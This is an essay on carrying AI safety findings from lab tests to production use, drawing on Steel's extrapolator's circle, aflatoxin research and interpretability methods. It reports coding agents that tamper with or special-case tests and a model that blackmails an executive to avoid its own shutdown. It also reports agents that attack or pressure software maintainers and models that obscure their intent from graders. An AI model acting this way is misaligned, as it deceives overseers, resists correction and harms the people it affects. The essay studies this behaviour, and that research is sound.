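# The extrapolator's circle and the use of interpretability to extrapolate AI misbehavior from the lab to production

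## Why a lab result about AI misbehavior may not carry over to production

The extrapolator's circle is a problem in the philosophy of science about carrying causal conclusions from one system to another. Researchers feed a suspect chemical to rats because they cannot feed it to people, and then want to conclude something about people. This extrapolation is only as good as the resemblance between the system studied (the source) and the system the conclusion is meant for (the target). But checking the resemblance seems to require the knowledge of the target that the researchers lacked. The philosopher Daniel Steel named the problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about biology and social science.

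AI safety testing faces the same difficulty. Researchers put AI models into constructed situations to find out what makes them lie, cheat or ignore instructions, but the same conditions may not have the same effect in production, meaning real use. Some hope to find out whether they do through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's neural network. If the same internal process produces misbehavior in both a lab transcript (the record of a model's inputs, words and actions in a test) and a production transcript, that seems like a reason to extrapolate from one to the other.

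### Impossible tests and office blackmail

Coding agents are AI models that write, run and revise software with little supervision. They usually work against a suite of automated tests, and sometimes no honest program can pass them all. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating by AI agents, created this situation on purpose by giving each coding task a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, a function for recognizing palindromes had to ignore case and punctuation, yet one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An agent that passes all five tests has either tampered with them or written in a special case for the contradictory one.

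Programmers meet this behavior in everyday use, but the careful measurements come from constructed tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests that combined the same functions. Every leading agent scored near the maximum on the visible tests, but the shortfall on the hidden ones grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cautions that such a gap is not a direct observation of tampering. An agent that tried honestly and failed could also produce one.

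Evidence from production is patchier. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, which evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. METR took 24 of them from public documents and believes that most of those happened in real use, but the 100-odd cheating solutions it also counted came from its own evaluations. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched transcripts posted on X and identified 698 incidents of covert or disobedient behavior between October 2025 and March 2026. Some involved kinds of behavior that researchers had previously reported only from experiments. People post what alarms them, so a collection like this can show that a behavior happens but gives little idea of how often.

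The blackmail example comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study that Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic, which develops Claude. According to *Esta IA intentó chantajear a un directivo*, an article in the Spanish news outlet OKDiario, Claude had access to a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and had scheduled Claude's shutdown for five that afternoon. Claude threatened to tell his wife and his superiors about the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had told Claude to blackmail anyone, but the researchers had deliberately closed off other options, and Anthropic reported that models preferred ethical options when they had them.

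Later results vary widely by model. *From 8B to Frontier* reran the scenario on 22 models and recorded blackmail in 94% of runs for DeepSeek V3.2 and 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0 to 1% for five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of those five, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the scenario as a test. So whether lab behavior carries over to production is just as much a question for models that behave well in the lab as for those that misbehave.

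No case of actual blackmail by an AI in real use seems to have come to light by late 2026. The closest is probably from February 2026, when an agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026), the volunteer gives 75% odds that the agent acted without direction, 20% that an operator directed the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. In July 2026, an agent being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) invented online identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The testers had switched off safety filters and opened up internet access, and AISI's *Incident Report* notes no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

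In both examples, a cause X leads to a behavior Y through some internal step Z, and this chain (X → Z → Y) is the mechanism.

| | Coding agent | Office blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| X, the cause | Tests that no honest solution can pass | A threat of shutdown, with compromising information at hand |
| Z, a candidate internal step | Rising activity of a "desperate" pattern | Activity of the same pattern |
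| Y, the behavior | Editing the tests or special-casing them | Threatening to disclose the information |
| Known from real use by late 2026 | Yes | No |

The candidate for Z comes from Anthropic's own research on Claude. As The Decoder reported, a pattern of internal activity that the researchers labelled "desperate" climbed steadily while Claude failed at a coding task with an unrealistic time limit. The model then took a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Artificially strengthening the pattern raised the rate of cheating, and strengthening a "calm" pattern lowered it. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* describes the "desperate" pattern in a blackmail scenario as well, where threats to restrict Claude's capabilities triggered it. (The labels do not imply that the model feels anything.)

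These results come from the lab. An agent in production might fake a passing test without any such pattern, simply because its training rewarded whatever made tests pass. Anthropic suggests that teaching models not to associate failing tests with desperation could make them less likely to write hacky code. Applying this suggestion to production assumes that Z has the same effect there as in the lab.

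### The dilemma

Suppose a lab study has established that impossible tests (X) raise Z in the coding agent and that Z leads to cheating (Y), and a researcher wants to conclude that impossible tests cause cheating in production too. If she knows nothing about the mechanism in production, she can only hope that production resembles the lab. If she does know that impossible tests raise Z in production and that Z leads to cheating there, she can draw her conclusion without the lab study. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) describes this redundancy, noting that anyone who has learned that X → Z → Y holds in the target, here production, can answer the question from the target alone.

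Seeing agents cheat on impossible tests in production does not show that the impossible tests cause the cheating either. The two might occur together for some other reason. For example, agents might cheat on long tasks whether or not the tests are passable, and long tasks might contain more impossible tests.

One could also assume that a lab result holds in production until someone finds a reason to doubt it. Steel calls this simple induction. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out an odd consequence of this approach. The less anyone knows about the source and the target, the fewer relevant differences they can name, and the easier it is to justify extrapolating.

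### From animal experiments to Steel

The argument is older than its name. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, directed it at experiments on animals. They started from the ordinary form of an argument by analogy: the source shares properties *a* to *e* with the target, the source also has property *f*, so the target probably has *f* as well. For an animal to serve as what they call a causal analogue model, one whose results count as evidence about humans, they required three things:

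1. The shared properties *a* to *e* must be causal properties.
2. Those properties must be causally connected with *f*, as its causes or its effects.
3. There must be no causally relevant disanalogies between source and target.

Most of LaFollette and Shanks's paper is about how often the third condition fails, and their best example is phenol. Mammals get rid of phenol by attaching sulphate or glucuronic acid to it, which makes it soluble in water and easier to excrete. Humans process 80% of it with sulphate and 12% with glucuronic acid, while rats process 45% and 40%. Pigs use glucuronic acid for about 95% and are deficient in the sulphate reaction, while cats are deficient in the glucuronic acid reaction. All four species get rid of phenol, so a researcher who looked only at that function would think they were interchangeable. LaFollette and Shanks call this inference the modeller's functional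 fallacy.

Different models may arrive at blackmail through different mechanisms. In *From 8B to Frontier*, small models almost never blackmailed when faced only with a threat to their continued operation; they needed a conflict over goals as well. DeepSeek Chat blackmailed in 24% of runs with the threat alone.

Kinship is not a safe guide either. Rats and mice gave the same result for only 70% of the substances tested for causing cancer, and agreement fell to 51% when the site of the cancer had to match. (The paper also makes something of humans being closer kin to pigs than to rats. Later genetic work reversed that, but the rat and mouse figures do not depend on it.)

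A defender of animal research can reply that the resemblance between source and target need only be partial. LaFollette and Shanks spell out what this requires. Suppose the source has mechanisms *a, b, c, d, e* and the target has *a, b, c, x, y*, and a stimulus produces its response in the source through *a, b, c*. We can expect the same response in the target only if *a, b, c* work independently of everything the two systems do not share. This condition may fail for the coding agent. The "desperate" pattern might rise in production exactly as in the lab, while an instruction to report contradictory tests, present only in production, engages another process that blocks the pattern's effect on behavior.

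Another reply is that rat tests can be trusted without comparing mechanisms because they have been right before. Critics answer that a past rate of agreement carries over to a new chemical only if the chemicals already compared are a representative sample, and nobody knows whether they are. A test that flags nearly everything will also have a good record on true positives. In one comparison, rats developed cancer from 19 of 20 substances that probably do not cause it in humans. The same doubt applies to AI tests that researchers tune until models misbehave. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail study, that they deliberately searched for interesting failures.

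The third condition creates the circle. According to LaFollette and Shanks, researchers can be confident that it holds only after they have run tests on humans, which using animals was meant to avoid. Later in the paper they make a slightly weaker claim, that by the time researchers know enough to trust the animal tests, they likely know *most* of what the tests were supposed to reveal. Steel's own answer, to compare only part of the mechanism, depends on the difference between knowing most of this and knowing all of it.

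They still see a use for animal research. An animal can serve as a hypothetical analogical model, a source of ideas that someone must then test on humans. A scientist who studied phenol in pigs would have wrongly guessed that humans rely on glucuronic acid, while one who studied rats would have guessed, more accurately, that sulphate plays a large role. Both guesses were reasonable, and only human data could show which was closer. They allow exceptions for crude effects, such as what concentrated sulphuric acid does to tissue, where differences between species hardly matter. By their reasoning, the blackmail scenario would be a reason to look for blackmail in production, but no evidence that anyone will find it. Lynch and colleagues come fairly close to this view when they call their new cases early warning signs for developers to measure and study, not real-world incidents.

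Steel extended the argument from animal research to extrapolation in general. Extrapolation is useful only when what we can learn from the target directly is seriously limited. A theory of extrapolation therefore has to explain how partial information about the target can justify trusting the source, even when that information is too limited to reveal the causal relationship by itself. LaFollette and Shanks saw the circle as a reason to stop using animals to test hypotheses about humans, but Steel thought a theory could meet this demand.

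### Terms for looking inside a network

With an AI model, partial information about the target can include measurements of Z. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and these numbers are its internal activity. Researchers can record and change them while the model runs.

A *feature* is a pattern in this activity, often a direction in the space of possible activity, that researchers take to represent something. The "desperate" pattern is one example. The further the coding agent's activity extends in that direction, the more active the feature is. The label is the researchers' interpretation, and whether the same feature appears in both a lab run and a production run is a separate question.

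A *circuit* is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. In the coding agent, a circuit might run from a feature for failing tests, through the "desperate" feature, to components that make the agent more likely to write the expected answer directly into the program. That circuit would be the X → Z → Y chain in more detail.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect some property from an agent's internal activity. For example, they can train one on recordings from many coding runs, each labeled honest or cheating, and then use it to classify new runs. If the probe is accurate, the activity contains information about whether the agent is cheating, but the agent's behavior may not depend on that information.

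A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network trained to split the model's activity into features. It learns to reconstruct that activity from a large set of candidate features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers then label the features by looking at the text that activates them. This could reveal a feature for special-casing tests even if nobody had thought to train a probe for it.

*Ablation* removes a feature's activity while the model runs. A common method replaces the activity *h* at some layer with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, where *v* is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. If after ablation a coding agent that would have cheated instead reports that the tests contradict the specification, the feature was contributing to the cheating.

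*Steering* adds to a feature's activity instead, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where the number α sets the strength. When Anthropic's researchers turned up the "desperate" pattern this way, they saw more cheating. A large α can push the network into a state that no ordinary coding task would produce. Steering therefore shows what a feature can cause, but researchers still need to check whether the feature has that effect in an unmodified agent.

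## Steel's answer: comparing only part of the mechanism

Steel's method, comparative process tracing, is to work out the mechanism in the source and then check only a few of its stages in the target. The hard part is choosing stages that reveal enough. Steel wanted a method that would still work when source and target differ in ways that matter, because they nearly always do. He thought the simpler proposals could not handle such differences.

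### Simple induction and stable capacities

Simple induction means assuming that systems are alike until a reason for doubt turns up, but anyone using it still needs some idea of which systems are similar enough for the assumption to apply. The usual criterion is some kind of relatedness, such as a shared evolutionary history or the same type of economy, but this is often not enough. For example, aflatoxins, which are poisons from molds that spoil food, cause cancer in rats, but experiments found no such effect in mice. The two species support opposite conclusions about whether aflatoxins endanger people, and simple induction offers no way to choose between them.

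Rats are a good stand-in for people when the question is about aflatoxin but a bad one when it is about statins, so researchers can't treat them as the better guide in every case. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* recounts the early history of compactin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins. Compactin blocks an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol. Akira Endo and his colleagues at the Japanese company Sankyo isolated it in 1972 and tried it on rats, where it had almost no effect on blood cholesterol. Sankyo more or less gave up on the drug but let Endo keep studying it. He found that rat livers respond to compactin by producing more of the enzyme, which cancels the drug's effect. In dogs and monkeys it lowered cholesterol considerably, and statins are now widely used.

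Another proposal appeals to capacities, an idea that the philosopher Nancy Cartwright developed. A capacity is a stable tendency to contribute to some effect, and a cause is supposed to keep its capacity across settings, even where other factors hide the result. If aflatoxin had a stable capacity to cause cancer, one good demonstration in any setting would be informative about all the others. But the mice are a reason to doubt that the capacity is stable across species, and researchers were trying to find out whether it extends to humans in the first place.

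*Models and mechanisms*, an early statement of comparative process tracing, finds the same fault in earlier accounts based on mechanisms. It requires a theory of extrapolation both to escape the circle and to explain how extrapolation can be justified despite causally relevant differences. Steel's main example of an account that falls short was a book by the philosopher Francesco Guala. According to Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, Guala agreed that mechanisms are central but treated the match between source and target as a hypothesis to test in each case. Steel replied that this does not escape the circle, since Guala did not specify where and how to compare the mechanisms.

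### Following a chain to its bottleneck

Khosrowi illustrates Steel's method with a chain of seven stages:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Here C is the cause and Y the effect. (X, which stood for the cause in the coding example, is now just one of the steps in between.)

Researchers first learn the whole chain in the source. For each proposed step, they look for a marker, an observable sign they would expect if, and preferably only if, that step is operating. This is feasible in rats because researchers can give the animals a substance and take samples at any stage.

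Next they judge where the target is likely to differ significantly from the source. Steel calls a difference significant if it could change whether the causal claim is true in the target. For example, a difference in how a compound is metabolized is significant if it affects whether the compound causes cancer. Suppose significant differences are likely only at Z and E.

They then look for a bottleneck, a late stage through which all of the cause's influence on the effect must pass. E is a bottleneck if changing C makes no further difference to Y once E is held fixed. In symbols, for all values *c* and *e*:

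P(Y | do(C = *c*), do(E = *e*)) = P(Y | do(E = *e*))

where "do" means that someone sets the variable by intervening, as opposed to just observing its value.

Finally, they compare source and target at E. If changing C changes E in the target much as it does in the source, then X, A, Z and B either work the same way in both or differ in ways that don't affect the extrapolation, so nobody has to examine Z separately. If changing C leaves E unchanged in the target, something upstream of E has blocked C's influence and the extrapolation fails.

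This avoids the circle because the researcher does not have to learn the whole chain in the target. In Khosrowi's version, she assumes that the last link, from E to Y, is the same as in the source, because source and target are unlikely to differ after E. Steel's method therefore still requires an assumption of sameness, as simple induction does, but it improves on simple induction by limiting that assumption to one link, about which she may have specific evidence.

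In the coding example, if the "desperate" pattern were the bottleneck, a researcher would check whether impossible tests raise it in production and rely on the lab results for the step from the pattern to cheating.

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the method a little differently, requiring researchers to establish only that the stages *between* the bottleneck and the outcome are similar. Relying on this comparison alone would be risky, since a difference upstream could stop the cause from reaching the bottleneck. The key difference in the aflatoxin case is of this kind.

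### Aflatoxin in mice, rats and people

Aflatoxin B1 is a particularly potent aflatoxin. People exposed to it had higher rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a leading cause of that cancer, so the virus might have explained the correlation. Feeding aflatoxin to randomly chosen people would have settled the matter, but it would have been unethical.

The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. In phase I, enzymes convert it into a form that can bind to DNA, and in phase II, other enzymes make that form harmless. In Steel's account, which Trott quotes, researchers found that phase I was similar in mice, rats and humans, and ran faster in mice. A comparison that stopped there would have suggested that mice were at least as vulnerable as rats. But phase II was extremely effective at detoxifying the compound in mice, but not in rats or humans.

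Aflatoxin metabolites that escape phase II can bind to DNA. In rat liver cells, they bound at sites containing guanine, one of the four DNA bases, and formed complexes called DNA adducts. Those cells then had unusually many mutations in which an adenine–thymine pair replaced a guanine–cytosine pair. Researchers observed this effect in living rats and in many kinds of cultured cells, including bacterial and human cells. They also found these mutations in activated oncogenes, which help drive cancer, in rats exposed to aflatoxin but not in unexposed rats.

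The adducts correspond most closely to E. A difference in phase II affects how many adducts form, so comparing adducts also tests the earlier steps. Rats were closer to humans than mice were on this measure too, and Steel concluded that the rat was the better guide.

But even rats formed substantially fewer adducts than humans. This difference between source and target does not undermine the extrapolation, because if adducts lead to cancer in rats, finding more of them in humans gives little reason to expect the effect to disappear.

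Trott goes further and suggests treating the effect in rats as a lower bound on the effect in humans. That assumes an adduct isn't much less likely to lead to a tumor in humans than in rats. If humans formed twice as many adducts as rats, but each was only a third as likely to lead to a tumor, the effect in humans would be two thirds of the effect in rats (2 × 1/3). Trott also takes the human measurements to come from cells in culture, and points out that a skeptic would want to see rat cells in culture as well, because the difference might be due to the culture rather than the species. The adduct levels are decent evidence that aflatoxin raises the risk of cancer in humans, but poor evidence of how much it raises it.

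### The extrapolation theorem

Steel backed the method with what he calls the extrapolation theorem, which concerns whether C is a positive causal factor for Y, meaning that raising C raises Y. According to Russo, Steel distinguishes two versions of this idea. On the comparative version, any dose of aflatoxin within some range produces more cancer than a baseline dose. The monotonic version is stronger because it requires cancer to keep rising with the dose throughout the range.

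The theorem uses the concepts of disruption and consonance. A disrupting factor blocks every mechanism from C to Y in some part of a population, so C has no effect on Y there. Effective phase II metabolism does this in mice, at least at the doses tested. A mechanism is positively consonant if none of its routes lower Y while others raise it.

*Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* (Pérez-González and Iranzo, 2021) adapts an example from Steel in which consonance fails. Soldiers on controlled diets lose weight when they exercise more, because they burn more calories. People who choose their own meals burn the calories too, but exercise also makes them hungrier, and some may end up heavier. The mechanism found in the soldiers still operates, but hunger counteracts it by making people eat more, which the controlled diet had prevented. A tightly controlled experiment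 can therefore make a mechanism look consonant when it is not consonant in ordinary life.

According to the theorem, if the mechanism is positively consonant, C is a positive causal factor for Y in the target exactly when more than zero percent of the target's members have an undisrupted mechanism. A simplified version is easy to derive. Let *u* be the share of the target with an undisrupted mechanism, and let Δ₁ be the average effect of C on Y among them. Everyone else has an effect of zero, so the average effect in the whole target is

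Δ = *u*Δ₁ + (1 − *u*) · 0 = *u*Δ₁

Consonance means that Δ₁ is positive, so Δ is positive exactly when *u* is. The routes have to be consonant *in the target*, because consonance in rats does not guarantee that Δ₁ is positive in humans.

This is a weak conclusion. If 2% of people have an undisrupted mechanism and exposure raises their risk by 10 percentage points, the average risk rises by 0.2 points, which is enough for aflatoxin to count as a positive causal factor. A health agency might want to act on that, but someone who wants to know how often coding agents will cheat in production would learn very little from a similar result.

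This weakness also lets Steel answer LaFollette and Shanks. They required that the source and target have no causally relevant differences, and claims like "other things being equal, aflatoxin causes cancer" can seem to require the same. Steel reads "other things being equal" as shorthand for a set of conditions sufficient for extrapolating the direction of an effect. The source and target can differ in causally relevant ways, as rats and humans do in their adduct levels, as long as the difference doesn't reverse the effect or block it in everyone.

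### What researchers must already know

Anyone using the method needs to know three things that the comparison at the bottleneck cannot supply:

1. Where the target is likely to differ from the source.
2. That no path from cause to effect bypasses the bottleneck, and that differences upstream would leave a distinctive mark on it.
3. That the routes from cause to effect are consonant.

The aflatoxin researchers had unusual help in finding the likely differences. Several animal species had already given different results, and working out why the results differed between mice and rats led the researchers to look at phase II in humans. Khosrowi counts this evidence about variation among species as part of what made the comparison possible, and a researcher with a single source doesn't have it. Pérez-González and Iranzo doubt that researchers can usually identify most of the places where differences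 are likely, because researchers know too little about the target, which in some cases does not exist yet.

Experiments on the source can partly test for a bypass. If researchers could prevent adducts from forming in rats and aflatoxin then caused no tumors, that would suggest that aflatoxin causes tumors in rats only through adducts. Humans could still have another route that rats lack. Similarly, the coding agent that cheats in production without any "desperate" pattern would be using a route that is absent in the lab.

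The first human trial of TGN1412 probably went wrong because of such a route. TGN1412 is an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells through a receptor called CD28. Researchers considered monkeys a valid model because the part of the receptor outside the cell is identical in monkeys and humans. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* reports that the volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that was harmless to monkeys. They developed a cytokine storm, a runaway immune reaction that damages organs. The likely explanation is that the type of T cell that drove the reaction carries CD28 in humans but not in monkeys.

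The researchers wanted to extrapolate the *absence* of an effect, which is harder than extrapolating its presence. Aflatoxin is a positive causal factor in humans if at least one mechanism is undisrupted and nothing opposes it. But concluding that a drug is safe requires ruling out every harmful route in the target, including routes the source never had. Developers face the harder task when they infer from a model's good behavior in the lab that it will behave well in production.

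Consonance is difficult to check for much the same reason. Repeating an experiment in widely different species helps somewhat. If the results agree, they probably do not depend on the peculiarities of any one species. If they differ, the reason may be an opposing mechanism, which researchers can then look for in humans. But agreement among the animals cannot by itself rule out an opposing mechanism that only humans have.

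### Did the rats justify the conclusion?

Khosrowi notes that Reiss (2010), in a review that shares the title of Steel's book, *Across the Boundaries*, questions whether even the aflatoxin researchers escaped the circle. The doubt has some basis, since evidence from humans could have provided much of the justification for their conclusion.

The most striking human evidence concerns p53, a gene that helps to prevent tumors. In 1991, *Nature* published two studies of p53 in human liver cancers. Bressac and colleagues reported selective G-to-T mutations, in which thymine replaces guanine on one strand of DNA, in tumors from southern Africa. Hsu and colleagues reported a mutational hotspot, a place in the gene where mutations cluster. A G-to-T mutation turns a guanine–cytosine pair into a thymine–adenine pair. Aflatoxin produces the same change in rats and in cultured cells, so it seemed to have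 caused the mutations in the human tumors.

Khosrowi also cites evidence from whole populations. A 1993 review by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, found that exposed people had a higher risk of liver cancer even after researchers accounted for hepatitis B. Given this finding and the p53 mutations, the rat studies may have added little.

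One answer is that a G-to-T mutation is evidence of aflatoxin exposure only to someone who already knows that aflatoxin causes such mutations, and this knowledge came from experiments. But those experiments could have used bacteria and cultured human cells instead of rats. The rats' distinctive contribution was to show that in a living animal, exposure leads both to these mutations in cancer genes and to tumors. That is evidence for the last link in the chain, which a researcher has to borrow. So the human evidence considerably weakens the view that a rat result was carried over to humans after a quick check at the bottleneck, but it does less to weaken the claim that the rats added something.

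*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* explains how evidence from rats and humans can together support a causal conclusion when neither is sufficient alone. The correlation between aflatoxin and liver cancer in humans may be due to something else, such as hepatitis B, and a causal result in rats may not apply to humans. But if the mechanisms are similar, the rat result makes it more credible that the human correlation is causal, and the human correlation makes it less likely that an opposing mechanism cancels the effect in humans. The human evidence was incomplete but still useful. The circle looks inescapable if we ignore that possibility and assume that knowledge of the target is either complete or useless.

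It is harder to say whether the method has succeeded anywhere besides aflatoxin. Pérez-González and Iranzo list two more examples in which similar mechanisms supported extrapolation to humans. One is the finding in rabbits that a cholesterol-rich diet causes hardening of the arteries, and the other is the finding in animals that the chemical benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer. Wilde and Parkkinen (2019) argue in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis* that the IARC's practice includes reliable extrapolation based on mechanisms.

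These examples are not clear successes for Steel's method. The early cholesterol researchers did not know enough about the disease to compare mechanisms in animals and humans. They became more confident because the result held in many species, although not in rats or dogs. Wilde and Parkkinen likewise argue for reliability from agreement across different sources of evidence. Compactin is a better example, because Endo traced the failure in rats to one stage of the mechanism and correctly predicted that the drug would work in species without it. Even there, the comparison only gave researchers enough confidence to test the drug on people. Pérez-González and Iranzo report that Steel acknowledged he could find no case in the social sciences in which similar mechanisms had justified an extrapolation.

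Reiss (2017) later objected to the two-step picture, in which researchers first establish a result in one system and then ask whether it holds in another. Reiss would have them start from the claim about the target and ask what evidence bears on it. The aflatoxin case can naturally be described this way, but researchers still have to compare mechanisms to decide how much the results in rats bear on a claim about humans.

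Khosrowi raises a different limit, which is that researchers have fewer traces to compare when nobody has yet tried the intervention in the target. In the aflatoxin case, both the exposure and the cancer had already occurred in humans.

### Causes without mechanisms, and extrapolation without tracing

Russo points out that even if the theorem applies and aflatoxin does raise the risk of cancer in humans, this does not establish *how* it does so, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of probabilities. She thinks a step is missing, because she sees inferring the mechanism in the target as the eventual aim of extrapolation.

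Russo's point is not a very serious criticism of the theorem, since Steel could reply that he only set out to extrapolate causal relevance. It matters more when people act on the conclusion. A developer might correctly infer that impossible tests cause cheating in production, but the tests might not cause it through the "desperate" pattern. Weakening the pattern might then reduce cheating in the lab but not in production.

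Russo also doubts that all extrapolation works the way Steel describes. When doctors apply the results of a randomized drug trial to the wider population, they do not usually compare mechanisms, though Steel might say they should.

In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, Guala (2010) calls Steel's account the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but considers it a more detailed version of reasoning by analogy, not a different kind of reasoning. Russo reports that Steel conceded this. The concession weakens his account little, since his contribution was to specify which causes to compare and where.

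Guala also suggests that extrapolation may sometimes work without process tracing. The evidence that two mechanisms are similar can be indirect, such as a well-confirmed theory that covers both systems or the fact that they function alike, though the phenol example showed that functional likeness is weaker evidence than it sounds. The early cholesterol research is a reasonable example of extrapolation without tracing, since it rested on agreement across species rather than a comparison of mechanisms.

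Guala and Steel both discuss an example from economics. Before the US Federal Communications Commission auctioned broadcasting licenses in 1994, economists tested several auction designs in the laboratory. The commission adopted one of them, and the results matched expectations. The organizers could set the rules of the real auction to match those of the experiment, so they created some of the similarity between source and target instead of having to discover all of it.

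### Where the method works best

Pérez-González and Iranzo argue that comparing mechanisms is much better at blocking an extrapolation than at justifying one. To justify it, researchers have to check most of the places where a significant difference could lie, or else find a bottleneck and establish that nothing bypasses it. A single significant difference is enough to block it, and researchers can find one while knowing little about the rest of the mechanism. This use of Steel's method is mostly unaffected by the objections to it, including the complaint by Howick and colleagues that mechanisms are usually too complex and too poorly understood to support extrapolation.

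Pérez-González and Iranzo cite two real cases that don't involve aflatoxin: the UK Medical Research Council's decision in the 1940s not to recommend streptomycin therapy, and the European Medicines Agency's refusal to approve the drug abaloparatide. In both, they say, relevant differences between mechanisms undermined an extrapolation.

Researchers can block an extrapolation without showing that the effect is absent from the target. When they found that mice detoxify aflatoxin unusually well, they learned that the healthy mice were no evidence that aflatoxin is safe for people. They still needed the data from rats, cell cultures and humans as evidence that it was dangerous.

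How much similarity is enough depends partly on the consequences of a mistake. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* notes that a committee may reject a drug on a reasonable suspicion that it harms people, well before anyone has established that it does. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the World Health Organization recommended some unregistered treatments on the basis of animal studies alone, because leaving patients untreated was certain to be catastrophic.

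## What changes when the target is a neural network

Aflatoxin researchers could not feed the poison to people or follow each stage of the mechanism in a living human liver. A developer can do the equivalent with an AI model, because anyone who has the model's *weights* can read and alter the activity of the same model that customers use. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the network turns input into output. The lab agent and the production agent often have the same weights, which makes them far more alike than a rat and a human.

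Both facts make Steel's method easier to apply. But such good access to production also raises the question of why anyone would need lab experiments.

### Experimenting on production directly

Suppose a customer's coding agent tampered with a test, and a researcher at the company that developed the agent has the transcript. She can run the same model on the transcript up to just before the tampering and record the network's activity. Since neither the weights nor the text have changed, this replay should reproduce the original activity almost exactly. She can then let the agent continue from that point a hundred times as normal and a hundred times with the "desperate" pattern ablated, and compare how often it cheats. To vary X instead of Z, she can replace the contradictory test with one that an honest program can pass.

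If these experiments work, they show that X → Z → Y holds in production, which makes the extrapolation from the lab entirely redundant, as Khosrowi described. Animal researchers could reply that they could not ethically experiment on the target, but nothing comparable stops a developer from running a model on an old transcript.

Developers already do something similar on a large scale. In June 2026, OpenAI released *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, kept the opening of each, and had a newer model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehavior appeared in the replies and compared those rates with the newer model's rates in production. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (*r* = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

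They did this without looking inside the network, so interpretability may be as redundant as the lab. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, also raises the possibility that researchers could do tasks such as detecting deception just as well with other methods.

### What a replay cannot show

A replay can only reveal failures that the recorded conversations trigger. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Lab researchers can create the conditions for such a failure as often as they like, if they have some idea what those conditions are.

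Old conversations also contain no examples of uses nobody has tried. A developer about to connect its agent to company email for the first time has no transcripts of the agent reading an email about its own shutdown. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that no finite set of behavioral tests can fully capture what a model will do in unforeseen circumstances.

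Even when there is a transcript, someone has to judge whether the agent misbehaved. This is easy in the lab, where the researchers planted the contradictory test themselves. In a customer's project, nobody may have noticed that a test conflicts with the specification, so a perfect score looks like success. Williams and colleagues had another model grade the replies. For misaligned actions, the grader could also read the reasoning that the graded model wrote before answering. They warn that future models may write less legible reasoning or learn to obscure their intent. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, hid the reasoning from the grader. The average error grew only a little, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model hides how unsure it is.

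Privacy removes much of the evidence. The ChatGPT analysis left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and all traffic from other companies' software, so it lacks most of the transcripts relevant to coding agents. The same researchers studied Codex separately, but they used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI's own employees.

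Coding agents are also the hardest to replay, because they act on files and servers that may have changed since. Recreating the original environment is often infeasible, and running an unreleased model on live systems risks the harm that the researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then had to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

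That is impressive, but an ablation experiment would be harder. An ablation that works makes the agent do something it did not do before, and the original run helps less when the new run takes a very different path.

The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations. They concluded that the biggest errors came mainly from differences between the replay setup and production, and much less from using conversations with an older model. They suspect a technical difference in how they generated the replies, which they have since fixed. The replays gave misleading rates even though they used the same weights and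 real conversations. In this respect a replay resembles the human cells in the aflatoxin experiments, which came from the target but were no longer in a body.

Outsiders such as academics and governments are worse off because they usually have neither the transcripts nor the weights of the leading commercial models. Sheahan and Carroll tested WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute for the transcripts. Their predictions were within about a factor of 11 of the actual rate 95% of the time. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents than for the rest. When a model's weights are public, outsiders can read its internal activity, but they still lack the transcripts from whoever runs it.

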